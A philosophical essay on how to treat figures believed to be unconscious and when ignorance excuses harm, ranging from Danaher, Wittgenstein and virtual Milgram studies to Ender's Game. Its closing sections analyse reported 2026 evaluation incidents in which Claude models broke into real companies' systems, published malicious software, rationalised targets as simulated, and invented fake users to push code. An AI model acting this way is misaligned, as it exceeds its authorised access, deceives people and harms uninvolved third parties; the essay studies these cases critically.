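Danaher's claim is about evidence, so an ethical behaviourist can still agree with sentientists that consciousness is what ultimately makes someone matter. We never observe another person's pain directly, so we infer it from what they do. Brain scans depend on this inference too, because neuroscientists learn which patterns of activity go with pleasure by asking people in scanners what they are feeling. If behaviour is good enough evidence in another person's case, Danaher thinks it must also be good enough for a robot or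 a zombie that behaves the same way. When a reviewer asked him about a *confirmed* zombie, he replied that this is an impossible hypothetical, because nothing could confirm the absence of experience strongly enough to outweigh the behaviour.

On this view, Conrad should treat Mr Hale as he would treat any man pleading to be let out of a cellar. If he doesn't, he violates a duty to Mr Hale, regardless of his own character or how he behaves by day.

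In *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020), Smids replies that the theory is strongest when we read it as an inference to the best explanation. We infer that a screaming man is in pain because pain best explains the scream. But then we should use all the relevant evidence, including how a robot was designed, what its designers intended and how its construction compares with human biology. If Conrad found that the program plays a recording of an actor whenever someone locks the cellar door, the recording would explain Mr Hale's pleading better than distress would.

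Danaher has a partial answer. He defines behaviour broadly enough to include the observable workings of a brain, so he can count hospital patients whose brains respond to commands when their bodies do not. But if the workings of a brain are behaviour, the workings of Mr Hale's program presumably are too, and they are nothing like those of a human brain. Mr Hale would then fail the test of behaving like a person, and Conrad could have good evidence that he feels nothing. If the program's workings don't count as behaviour, ethical behaviourism requires Conrad to ignore the most informative evidence he has.

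The theory is more convincing for agents who can't check whether the figures they meet can feel. A visitor to the town who hears shouting from the cellar and doesn't know about the program has strong reason to open the door. The expected value rule also supports opening it, since the visitor should think it very likely that Mr Hale can suffer.

### Mr Hale's place in the town

*Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* groups ethical behaviourism with ethical relationism as forms of "minimalism" about moral status. Relationists such as Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel object to deciding how to treat a being by first finding out what it is like. Coeckelbergh argues that we have no neutral view of what a robot is, because the language we use about it and the social setting in which we meet it shape what we see. He adds that humans who judge the moral status of non-humans have already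 placed themselves above them. Gunkel draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that another being's face makes a demand on us before we know anything else about it.

The townspeople know Mr Hale by name, ask after his knee and complain about his hedge. A relationist can say that these dealings have made him a neighbour, and that Conrad violates what he owes a neighbour. On this view, Conrad wrongs Mr Hale, but the wrong depends on Mr Hale's place in the life of the town and not on anything inside him.

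This makes the neighbour's protection depend on other people's habits. If the townspeople had always called shadow people "fittings" and kept them in sheds, Conrad's neighbour would have had no such place, and Conrad might be doing nothing wrong. That may be acceptable for a being that feels nothing, but a town could treat some of its conscious residents the same way. Those residents would need protection most and have the fewest relationships to provide it.

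Coeckelbergh himself recalls that white men long denied rights to women and non-white people, whom they perceived as having lesser or different needs, and he concludes that we should accept we may be wrong about who has moral standing. This is good advice, especially for Conrad, who has an obvious interest in believing that Mr Hale is empty. But it fits awkwardly with relationism, because the most natural explanation of those men's mistake is that the people they excluded had needs and feelings, whatever anyone said about them.

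### Fichte's voice of conscience

Johann Gottlieb Fichte thought that someone could have a seemingly perfect argument that other people are unreal and still be obliged to treat them as real. The narrator of his 1800 book has become convinced that the material world exists only in his knowledge. The same reasoning suggests that other people, too, are only products of his mind. He can't refute it, and every attempt raises a further doubt, such as whether he really feels an impulse to act or only thinks he does.

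Fichte escapes his doubts by deciding to accept the ordinary view of the world on what he calls faith. An inner voice tells him that he exists to act and not merely to know, and he could never obey it if he took his doubts seriously. "Conscience alone is the root of all truth," he says in *The Vocation of Man*, and whatever opposes conscience must be false even if he can't find the mistake. He believes conscience requires us to treat the beings who appear to be like us as free and independent, and to respect and promote their purposes, whatever we might conclude about them through speculation.

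If Fichte is right, Conrad should unlock the cellar without waiting to find an error in his reasoning, even though Mr Hale gains nothing from it. Fichte holds that we are responsible for what we will and not for the results, so Conrad's fault would be in his will.

This is a better reply to a general sceptic than to Conrad. A doubt about whether anyone else exists applies equally to everybody you meet, so it gives you no particular reason to be cruel to one of them, and you might as well carry on as before. Conrad's evidence, however, is only about Mr Hale. We use the same kind of evidence to tell that a mannequin in a shop window isn't a customer, and we don't seem to be morally required to treat the mannequin as a person.

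Fichte's rule is also dangerous if conscience can be mistaken. Someone brought up to feel that foreigners don't count could reject every argument to the contrary as speculation. Fichte might say that this feeling isn't the true voice of conscience, but then people need a way to tell the two apart, and evidence about how foreigners feel would be an obvious place to start.

### An attitude towards a soul

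Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that we normally *believe* that other people have minds. "My attitude towards him is an attitude towards a soul," he wrote of a friend, adding that he was not "of the opinion" that the man had one. Säätelä, in *Human Beings and Automatons*, contrasts this with John Stuart Mill's view that I must believe either that other humans are alive or that they are automatons. For Wittgenstein, the attitude consists in how we react to people. We see a friend's face as sad, rather than inferring sadness from the movements of his mouth. You would have to change as a person to lose this attitude, whereas you can give up an opinion and remain much the same.

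Wittgenstein suggests that someone alone in a room may be able to imagine that other people are automatons, and may find the thought slightly uncanny. He then proposes that they watch children playing in the street and tell themselves that all the children's liveliness is mere automatism. He predicts that the words will either become meaningless or produce some kind of uncanny feeling. He also says that he could learn in a physiology class that humans are automatons without it affecting his attitude towards anyone.

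Philosophers disagree about how fundamental this attitude is. On one reading described in *All Souls*, it is the background against which particular opinions about a person make sense. Another reading is close to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires because this helps us predict what it will do. An agent could presumably drop such a stance when it stopped being useful, but on the first reading the attitude isn't optional in this way. Weiberg (2024), reviewing a book on Wittgenstein, reports its argument that our behaviour towards others presupposes the attitude even before we can speak, so the sceptic's question about whether they have minds rests on a confusion.

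In his lectures, Wittgenstein described a tribe whose members regard their slaves as automatons, although the slaves have human bodies and speak the tribe's language. When a slave is mortally injured and screams, no master looks away in horror, any more than he would if the ceiling fell on a printing press. Säätelä argues that the masters don't lack information, and that they are so unlike us that we may not be able to fully imagine them. He adds that our attitude doesn't turn a body into a person. A sentientist would say more simply that the slaves are in agony and the masters are wrong about it. That seems to be a mistake about the facts, even if telling the masters about it would not be enough to change them.

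Conrad shares the masters' opinion but not their attitude. A master who really saw a slave as a printing press would have no reason to stand outside a cellar and listen to him. Conrad listens because Mr Hale's pleading moves him as a person's would, and he enjoys it. His pleasure depends on responding to Mr Hale as a man while telling himself that there is no man there. If he only switched Mr Hale off every night to save electricity, he would be treating him much as the masters treat their slaves, and since Mr Hale really is empty, it would be hard to say what was wrong with that.

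## How do people treat figures they know are artificial?

Conrad knows that Mr Hale is empty and still responds to him as he would to a man. Psychologists have found milder versions of this split between knowledge and response in volunteers by giving them the chance to shock, shoot or cheat figures they know are artificial.

### Electric shocks for a virtual woman

In the 1960s, Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale that they were helping with a study of punishment and learning. Each had to give another volunteer, the Learner, a stronger electric shock every time he made a mistake. The Learner was really Milgram's accomplice and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that. In one version, 65% of 40 people went all the way to 450 volts despite his screams. Ethical objections to deceiving and distressing people put an end to such experiments. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley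 Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) avoided part of the problem, the deception, by using a Learner whom every participant knew to be a computer-generated woman.

The participants were 34 staff and students at University College London. They read word puzzles aloud to the Learner, who answered 20 of the 32 incorrectly. Twenty-three participants could see her behind a partition. She reacted to the shocks with growing discomfort, protested that she wanted to stop, and near the end slumped forward and went silent. The other 11 met her for a few seconds at the start and then saw only her answers, as text on a screen.

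All 11 people in the text group gave all 20 shocks. Of the 23 who could see her, 17 did so and six stopped early, three of them just before the final shock, when she seemed to be unconscious. Twelve of the 23 said afterwards that they had wanted to stop at some point, compared with one of the 11. The average heart rate of those who could see her rose from 70 beats per minute at rest to 78 by the end. In the text group it rose at first, then fell almost to where it had started.

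The participants' hesitation is harder to explain as excitement. Under the rules, silence counted as a wrong answer. When the Learner did not answer the 28th question, those who could see her staring at them waited a median of 23 seconds before saying "Incorrect", compared with 7 seconds in the text group. Eight of them read the question out again. One called "Hello? Hello?" and, apparently worried, told the experimenter that the Learner wasn't answering. Two others admitted that they had stressed the correct words to help her. Sparrow would presumably not call this kindness, since the Learner could gain nothing from it, but a kind person would have done the same for a real woman.

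The comparison between the groups is seriously flawed because the Learner in the text condition never protested, so we can't tell whether her face, her voice or her complaints made the difference. Slater and colleagues acknowledge this. In a pilot with three people, they tried a visible Learner who showed no discomfort, and one participant thought he could see some anyway. The sample was also small. The researchers excluded a participant who stopped after five shocks, so the published number of early withdrawals is a little too low.

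All the participants said in interviews that the experience had given them negative feelings. Some were upset directly, while others were upset when they imagined the situation was real, so their feeling was about an imagined woman rather than the one on the screen. Some said they could continue only by reminding themselves that nothing was really happening. I think this is good evidence that their distress was not a moral judgment, because when they considered whether they were hurting anyone, they concluded that they weren't, which allowed them to press the button. The six who left may have thought it was wrong to go on, or they may just have found it unpleasant, since they were free to leave at any time without giving a reason.

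The participants kept something of what Wittgenstein called an attitude towards a soul, even though they were certain that no soul was there. Their belief was correct, unlike that of someone who tells himself that the children in the street are automatons.

The study may also have had real victims, the people giving the shocks. The review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* quotes a critic who thought the experience "capable of traumatizing its subject despite its virtual nature". The researchers took steps to make sure any distress would pass. Before each participant left, the virtual woman reappeared and said, "Nothing happened, I'm fine."

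### Guilty players

Most people who play violent games say they don't feel bad about it because they know that nobody is getting hurt. The psychologist Tilo Hartmann doubts that this is the full explanation. His paper *The "Moral Disengagement in Violent Videogames" Model* describes an experiment with a modified version of the shooting game *Operation Flashpoint*. All the participants first watched a scene of United Nations soldiers approaching a torture camp to shut it down. The researchers then randomly assigned them to play either a UN soldier attacking the camp or a paramilitary defending it. Those who defended the camp felt guiltier about the people they shot. Hartmann and two colleagues re-analysed the data in 2010 and found that unjustified violence produced more guilt in more empathetic players.

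In a second experiment by the same researchers, participants shot characters whose names, jobs, families and personal tastes they either knew or didn't know. They felt guiltier about shooting characters they knew something about, and this was again especially true of the more empathetic participants.

None of the targets in either experiment could be hurt, so differences in harm can't explain the differences in guilt. Adding a sentence about a character's wife doesn't make him any more conscious. The guilt seems to depend on the story, much as a reader's grief does when a character she likes dies. The guilt was also self-reported, so people who had just defended a torture camp may have answered partly according to how guilty they thought they ought to feel.

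Hartmann attributes the guilt to a fast, automatic process that responds to a face and a voice as if someone were there, even while a slower process keeps track of the fact that nobody is. If this is right, game designers can't rely on players' knowledge that nobody is there to keep them comfortable, so they also supply excuses, such as a good cause or an enemy without a face. He cites an analysis of 189 military shooting games which found that 64% were set in the Second World War, where it is easy to tell which side is in the right.

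He also mentions several rival explanations for why players usually feel no guilt. Experienced players may stop seeing the characters as social beings, or may see only targets during intense play. Or people may enjoy doing something that feels wrong when they know it doesn't matter. The last explanation sounds a lot like Conrad.

### Cheating a program

Unlike the Learner and the soldiers, the artificial partner in *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) had no body or face. The researchers recruited people online to play games for money against either another person or an AI. In the first experiments, they described the AI as being developed to reason similarly to humans. The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same position.

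Their clearest result comes from the Trust game. The first player can end the game at once, giving both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for herself with nothing for her partner. A point was worth two cents, so betraying a partner's trust earned an extra 60 cents. Of the second players, 75% chose the fair split with a human partner, but only 34% did with an AI.

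People took advantage of the AI when they could earn more money by doing so, and neither distrust of machines nor a wish to beat them seems to explain this. Among second players, 83% had expected the AI to cooperate, compared with 79% who had expected it of a human, and they made their own choice knowing that the partner had already trusted them. To test whether people enjoy beating machines, the researchers used a game called Stag Hunt, in which betraying a cooperative partner leaves you ahead of the partner but with less money than you would have had by cooperating. If people mainly wanted to win, they should have betrayed the AI here too, but 80% cooperated with it, which was not significantly different from the 86% who cooperated with a human.

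In a game designed for the study, the partner could take a risk that benefited only the participant. If a human took that risk, 43% of participants returned the favour, compared with 22% if an AI did. Participants who took everything from the AI felt significantly less guilty than those who took everything from a person.

The participants' choices are consistent with caring about others. In the first Trust experiment, nobody received the money the AI earned. If you believe that a program feels nothing and has no owner who will be paid, then giving up 60 cents so that it can have 70 points is a waste. Someone who shares money with a person but not with a program is treating the two differently because only the person can use it, and a sentientist could recommend doing so.

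The case changes if the program earns money for somebody, as the pensioner's furniture-selling program does. In four further experiments, Karpus and colleagues told half the participants that the AI was earning money for an institution it represented, and the money did go there. People still tended to exploit the AI in the Trust game, although taking the extra 30 points now deprived the institution of 70. This looks more like indifference to whoever is behind the figure, but the participants may not have pictured anyone losing out, and the researchers say that earning money for an institution isn't the same as benefiting a particular person. Other experiments have since found that people share more with a computer when they know that its winnings determine what another human is paid.

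### Japan and the United States

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of the 604 who had played in the United States. In hypotheses registered in advance, they predicted that Japanese participants would exploit the AI too, though perhaps less. The table gives the share of players who cooperated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time, and each earns more by betraying a partner who cooperates.

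| | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

In Japan, people did not cooperate statistically significantly less with AI partners than with human partners in any comparison. That doesn't prove that Japanese players treat the two alike. When the researchers combined the cases in which a player could exploit a partner's cooperation, 61% cooperated with an AI and 69% with a human. A study this large had only a 23% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, although it comes mainly from the Trust game.

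Japanese players also reported more guilt than Americans after exploiting an AI. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese players rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, and Americans rated theirs at 0.7. Americans who had exploited a human averaged only 1.5, so they reported little guilt about exploiting people either.

Karpus and colleagues mention earlier research in which Japanese participants were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel pleasure and pain. If that explains the result, the two groups may have similar values but disagree about whether robots can feel. But the Japanese players may have been more concerned about their reputation, or more inclined to imagine a human who would benefit from the AI's success. The researchers didn't test these explanations. They collected the Japanese data in the summer of 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and people who have since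 spent hours talking to chatbots might behave differently.

### Does it carry over to people?

Kant claimed that cruelty to animals dulls our sympathy for humans. Similarly, people who get used to exploiting or shooting artificial figures might start to treat real people worse. Karpus and colleagues raise this possibility, but their participants each played a single game, so the experiment couldn't detect such an effect. The more direct evidence comes from violent video games, and it is mixed.

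Guilt about game violence wears off with repeated play. In *Repeated play reduces video games' ability to elicit guilt* (2017), participants played the same violent game on four days, as either a UN soldier or a terrorist. On the fifth day, everyone played a new game as a terrorist. The original game produced less guilt as the days went by, and this effect could extend to the new game. The decline could mean that the players were becoming callous, but we would also expect it if they were getting better at telling characters from people.

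To decide between these interpretations, we need to know how players respond to real people. *Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect* describes an experiment on 89 men who had no previous experience of violent games. For two weeks, they played either a highly violent game or a non-violent version, and the researchers used brain scans and behavioural measures to study their empathy for pain and their emotional reactions to violence. The violent game had no negative effect on either. This counts against the idea that two weeks of virtual killing hardens people, or at least men, but it doesn't rule out an effect from years of play or on people who seek out such games.

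Happ, Melzer and Steffgen (2014) cite earlier research reporting that playing violent games leads to less empathetic responses than playing non-violent ones, and that repeated exposure increases antisocial behaviour. But where a study only compares people who already play violent games with people who don't, less empathetic people may simply have chosen those games. Guilt could even have the opposite effect. Grizzard (2014) predicted that committing unjustified violence in a game would make fairness more prominent in players' minds. A player who feels bad about defending a torture camp might therefore leave the game slightly more alert to injustice.

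We can learn little from these experiments about people who mistreat chatbots. A player who shoots a soldier in a video game will probably never shoot anyone in real life, but a customer who swears at a chatbot uses words she might also use to a human clerk, often in the same kind of text window, so the habit could transfer more easily to people. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to be curt or polite to a chatbot for several weeks, then asking human staff who don't know the assignments to rate how each person treats them.

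## Is an agent to blame when a supposedly simulated victim turns out to be real?

The volunteers who shocked a virtual woman or shot computer soldiers were right that nobody was there to be hurt, but a boy in Orson Scott Card's 1985 novel *Ender's Game* is wrong to assume the same. Ender Wiggin is training to command a fleet against an alien species, and his teachers have him fight a series of battles that they call simulations. In the last one, he fires a weapon that destroys the enemy's home planet. The adults who are watching celebrate and thank God. He then learns that the battle was real and that he has wiped out a species.

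Card insists that Ender is innocent. When a critic compared Ender to Hitler, Card replied that the two were moral opposites, because Hitler knew what he was doing and Ender did not. In the sequel, *Speaker for the Dead*, Ender has founded a religion whose only doctrine is that good and evil exist "entirely in human motive, and not at all in the act". A critic at Salon (2013) thinks Card goes further and treats the destruction as more moral because an innocent carried it out unknowingly.

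Kessel (2004), in *Creating the Innocent Killer*, argues that Card rigs the plot to make this doctrine look true. Kessel accepts that intentions matter, and in a 2009 postscript he writes that judging people only by results would be "cruel and rigid", but he denies that only intentions matter. He points out that Ender knew exactly what the weapon would do to a planet, and that Ender and his commanders were preparing for this very battle, so the trick only made it happen sooner. On this reading, Ender resembles a pilot who bombs a city in what he thinks is a rehearsal, a week before he is due to bomb it for real.

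But someone who thinks he is only rehearsing an act can still refuse to do it for real. In the novel, the officers explain that they had to trick Ender because anyone with enough compassion to understand the enemy could not have knowingly destroyed it. If they were right, Ender would never have done it without the false belief, so he has a much better excuse than the pilot. The officers have no excuse, and one of them tells him, "We aimed you. We're responsible."

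Kessel's other objection, which applies well beyond the novel, is that a morality of pure intention assumes that good people always know their own motives. Ender never mistakes a selfish motive for a noble one, but real people often do, and they can come to believe whatever makes their conduct acceptable.

### Descartes and the dogs

In the most notorious historical case, nobody tricked the people who did the harm. Nicolas Fontaine, who lived among the religious scholars at Port-Royal, near Paris, wrote in his memoirs that some of them adopted René Descartes's theory that animals are machines. They nailed live dogs to boards by the paws and cut them open to watch the blood circulate. They laughed at anyone who pitied the dogs and said the cries were only the noise of a little spring that somebody had touched.

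The evidence for this is thin. Fontaine wrote decades after the events, and his memoirs appeared only in the 1730s, more than twenty years after his death. People also cut open live animals without relying on Descartes's theory. William Harvey did it for his 1628 book on the circulation of the blood, nine years before Descartes published his account of animals as machines. Robert Hooke opened a dog's chest in 1664 and kept the animal alive with bellows. He wrote afterwards that he was reluctant to repeat the experiment because of "the torture of the creature", but he repeated it three years later. So the fact that someone dissected living animals doesn't show that he thought they felt nothing.

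Scholars also disagree about what Descartes believed. In a 1649 letter to the philosopher Henry More, he says he doesn't deny that animals have sensation, in so far as it depends on a bodily organ. John Cottingham argues from such passages that Descartes never held the brutal view his critics attribute to him. Others reply that by "sensation" he meant only a process in the nerves, which a machine could have without feeling anything.

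In the same letter, Descartes concedes that nobody can prove that animals lack thought, because the human mind can't reach into their hearts. He also says his opinion is kind to human beings, since it clears them of suspicion of crime when they eat or kill animals. These remarks matter more for the question of blame, because a dissector who relied on Descartes could have learned from him that the theory was unproven and convenient.

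### Wrong on the facts, wrong on the evidence

Derek Parfit distinguished several senses in which an act can be wrong. An act is wrong relative to the facts if it would be wrong for someone who knew everything relevant. It is wrong relative to the evidence if it would be wrong for someone who believed what the evidence supports. It is wrong relative to the agent's beliefs if it would be wrong supposing those beliefs were true.

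Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, describe putting sugar in the tea without knowing that the sugar contains arsenic. You should not have done it relative to the facts, but it was not wrong relative to your evidence, and they think you should be excused. If the tin has a skull on the label and you decide that it must be a joke, your act is still fine relative to your beliefs, but it is now wrong relative to the evidence.

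Ender is much like the person with the unmarked tin, because the only people he could have asked were lying to him. If the story of Port-Royal is true, the dissectors were more like the person who explains away the skull. A dog's screams and struggles under the knife are strong evidence of pain, and the dissectors had only a disputed theory against it.

An act can be wrong even when the evidence shows that its victim is probably unreal, because by the expected value rule a small chance of grave harm can outweigh the act's benefit. But someone who does what is wrong on the evidence isn't always to blame. They may be too young, too frightened or too badly taught to see what the evidence supports, so we need to know when a mistake is the agent's own fault.

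### When is ignorance your own fault?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* discusses a case in which John presses a button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls. On the standard account, John is to blame only if he knew what the button would do to her or was at fault for not knowing.

*In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) describes a lifeguard who is at fault in this way. Anne pulls a drowning infant from a pool and performs ordinary CPR. The infant dies, though the special procedure for infants would have worked. Anne doesn't know that procedure because she slipped out of her training for a cigarette, knowing she might miss something important. She does her best at the poolside, and we blame her for having left the training.

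Gideon Rosen argued in the early 2000s that all blame for acts done in ignorance has to work like this. His reasoning goes as follows:

1. If you do wrong out of ignorance, you are to blame only if you are to blame for the ignorance.
2. You are to blame for the ignorance only if it came from an earlier failure, such as not asking or not checking, for which you are to blame.
3. If you didn't know at the time that you ought to ask or check, that failure was also done in ignorance, and we have to look for a still earlier one.
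4. So blame requires that, somewhere in the chain, you did something you knew you should not do.

If Anne knew that she shouldn't leave, she knowingly did wrong by leaving. If she sincerely thought that ten minutes off would be fine, we have to ask how she came to think so. Rosen thinks we can rarely be sure that anyone ever knowingly did wrong, and so we should rarely be confident that anyone is to blame. He applies this to moral ignorance as well. An ancient Hittite slaveholder, in a society where nobody questioned slavery, wronged his slaves but may not have been to blame.

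This excuses many people, because much harm comes from carelessness and careless people seldom decide to be careless. A driver who pulls out without looking may never have chosen to become someone who doesn't look. Some philosophers therefore hold that you can be directly to blame for not knowing something if you could and should have noticed it. Others would blame the slaveholder because he saw his slaves suffer and wasn't troubled, which shows too little concern for them whatever he thought was permissible.

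Guerrero (2007) argues against the claim that people who act from ignorance are to blame for the act only if they are to blame for the ignorance. He defends the principle in his title, *Don't Know, Don't Kill*. Roughly, if you know that you don't know whether a living thing has significant moral status, you are to blame for killing it, unless you believe that something of real moral weight requires you to. This holds even if your uncertainty isn't your fault. A hunter with excellent eyesight who can't tell whether the shape in the bushes is a deer or a child is still to blame if he shoots.

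A defender of Rosen can reply that ignorance doesn't excuse the hunter, because he knows that he might be about to kill a child and that this is a terrible risk to take. The harder case for Rosen is someone who has thought about whether a certain kind of animal matters, remains unsure, and kills one for dinner without realising that doubt is a reason to hold back. Guerrero would blame this person, and suggests that his arguments count against much of the killing of animals for food.

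Under the principle, a dissector who had taken in what Descartes wrote to More would also be to blame, unless he thought the circulation of the blood important enough to justify the risk. The principle doesn't obviously apply to a dissector who felt sure that dogs, like clocks, feel nothing, because he didn't realize that he didn't know. This is a serious gap, because people can escape the principle by talking themselves out of doubts that more honest people would admit. To judge the confident dissector, we have to ask how he became so confident.

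### Claude on the open internet

In 2026, AI systems made mistakes much like Ender's. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, describes how versions of the company's AI model, Claude, broke into the computer systems of real organisations during tests. Anthropic began its investigation two days after its rival OpenAI disclosed a similar break-in.

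Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, one of which was hit in four runs. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the player breaks into a fictional company's network to find a hidden piece of text. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look.

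Three versions of Claude were involved, and each responded differently to signs that its targets were real.

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it found the real company, took passwords and other credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised each time that the system was real. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, and in none did it stop.
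- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers use. It noted early on that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was a fake, partly because the date on the machines was 2026. Fifteen real systems ran the software, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
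- An internal research model, which Anthropic had not released, broke into one company's systems while searching for its intended target. It later concluded that the company was real and had nothing to do with the exercise, and it stopped.

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can be a moral agent or have beliefs. We can leave that open and ask whether a person who had the same evidence as the model and did the same things would have an excuse.

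Anthropic made two remarks in July that seem to give different answers. The first, which did not stand for long, was that the false instructions had led its models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. The second was that Mythos 5, in going as far as it did, fell short of ideal behaviour "regardless of what it believed". The remarks are compatible if the belief was reasonable but left enough doubt that Mythos 5 should still have held back.

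### What the models made of the evidence

Anthropic withdrew much of the excuse in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026). It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models read the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on.

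The researchers based this partly on replays. They cut the record of an incident at a chosen point, changed what the model had just read, and let it continue many times to see whether it acted differently. They also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the output that the original had received during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, whereas the original had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its steps during the incident.

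| Model | How it described its targets | What reliably stopped it in replays |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A note from the operator that access was prohibited |
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet |
| Internal research model | Simulated, and later real | A statement that the target was real, inserted into its own reasoning |

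Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and it tried seven more times. Meanwhile, it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. After finding this case, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

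Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models did the damage, and other AI models graded many of the replays. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its interpretation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says the company also agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, for an initial eight weeks. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that report covers AI research and is separate from the hacking investigation.

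### Do the models have an excuse?

Opus 4.7 can't use the excuse that it thought its victim was simulated, because its mistake was about permission. It was like a locksmith who goes to the wrong house, sees a family's photographs on the wall, and assumes the family agreed to let him in. When researchers asked in replays whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it admitted every time that its actions were not permitted.

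So a single question would have been enough, and Opus 4.7 almost never asked it. For Rosen, it matters whether the model realised that it ought to ask. Nothing Anthropic reports suggests that it did, so on his view a person in its place might not be to blame. But if people can be directly at fault for missing what they could easily have noticed, such a person clearly would be. The second verdict seems better here, because a professional who breaks into computers has to check whose they are, and one who never thinks to check puts other people at risk.

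Mythos 5 did consider whether the internet was real. Guerrero's principle is about killing, but we can adapt it to this case. An agent that knows it doesn't know whether a system is real shouldn't attack it without a very good reason, and winning an exercise isn't one. One could reply that Mythos 5 had settled the question before it acted, since it declared itself fairly confident that the internet was simulated. The confident dissector escaped the principle in the same way, but here we have a record of how the confidence arose. When researchers interrupted replays soon after Mythos 5 had committed to the plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that it might affect the real world. By the time it published the software, that figure had fallen to almost zero, even though evidence that the internet was real had kept accumulating.

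The most damaging result came when the researchers made the internet look more real at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. This raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If it had thought the attack acceptable because it believed nobody was there, weakening that belief should have made it more hesitant. Only a flat statement that the system was real kept it from publishing the software by its original route, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do it. Guerrero has in mind someone like this, who holds back only when he is certain there is a victim.

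None of this proves that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and attempts to read its internal states gave only weak hints of hidden doubt. But people who deceive themselves are often sincere too, so Kessel's complaint about Card applies here as well. We can't acquit an agent simply because it describes its own motives as innocent.

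The internal research model looks the best of the three, since it stopped when it recognised a real company. It had also spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, which Mythos 5 never did systematically. But it interpreted the results with the same bias, and when the researchers replayed the moment it recognised the company, it backed off within the next ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. Anthropic concluded that the original decision may have been lucky. The model deserves some credit for stopping, but not much trust.

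In the agent's favour, it ended the task within a few turns of losing its target every time the researchers gave it a way to do so without penalty. The early Opus 4.6 also sought a way out. Like an employee whose resignation letter keeps bouncing, an agent that can't quit has a grievance, but it can still refuse to intrude on a stranger.

### The people who gave the instructions

*Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) quotes security researcher Charlie Eriksen, who worried that nobody seemed to be monitoring the tests as they ran and asked who is ultimately responsible when an autonomous agent causes harm. In Card's novel, the officers are responsible for what Ender did because they deliberately deceived him. Anthropic and Irregular gave Claude a false instruction by mistake, so the charge against them would be negligence.

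If we follow Rosen and trace the models' errors back to an earlier failure, we soon reach decisions that people made. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, which lacked this training, because employees found it much more usable. It now calls leaving the training out a mistake and thinks this probably contributed to the model's unusual behaviour. It adds that because so many training tasks really are simulations, its models may lean towards assuming a task is simulated whenever they are unsure.

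Rosen's question then applies to the staff. They had some weak evidence that the extra training made the model lazy, and their tests showed only a small decline without it. Unless somebody knew that they ought to look harder, his view would excuse them too, leaving real victims and nobody to blame. That is a reason to doubt that blame always requires someone to have knowingly done wrong, and to separate blame from responsibility for putting things right. Anthropic accepted that responsibility when it said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone.

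### Told that the victim is real

Another incident further weakens the excuse of ignorance. Between 25 and 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise, but with internet access deliberately turned on. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one run, it tried to get malicious code into a software project unrelated to the test. When the project's maintainer rejected the code, Mythos 5 invented other users to vouch for it, but the maintainer refused again.

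AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in further tests, AISI repeatedly told the model that its targets were real people unrelated to the exercise. The model often acknowledged that continuing would cause harm, and continued anyway. Its private reasoning still frequently treated the real targets as simulated. If someone has told you plainly that the victim is real, believing otherwise can hardly excuse you on any of these theories, unless you have good evidence that the speaker is wrong.

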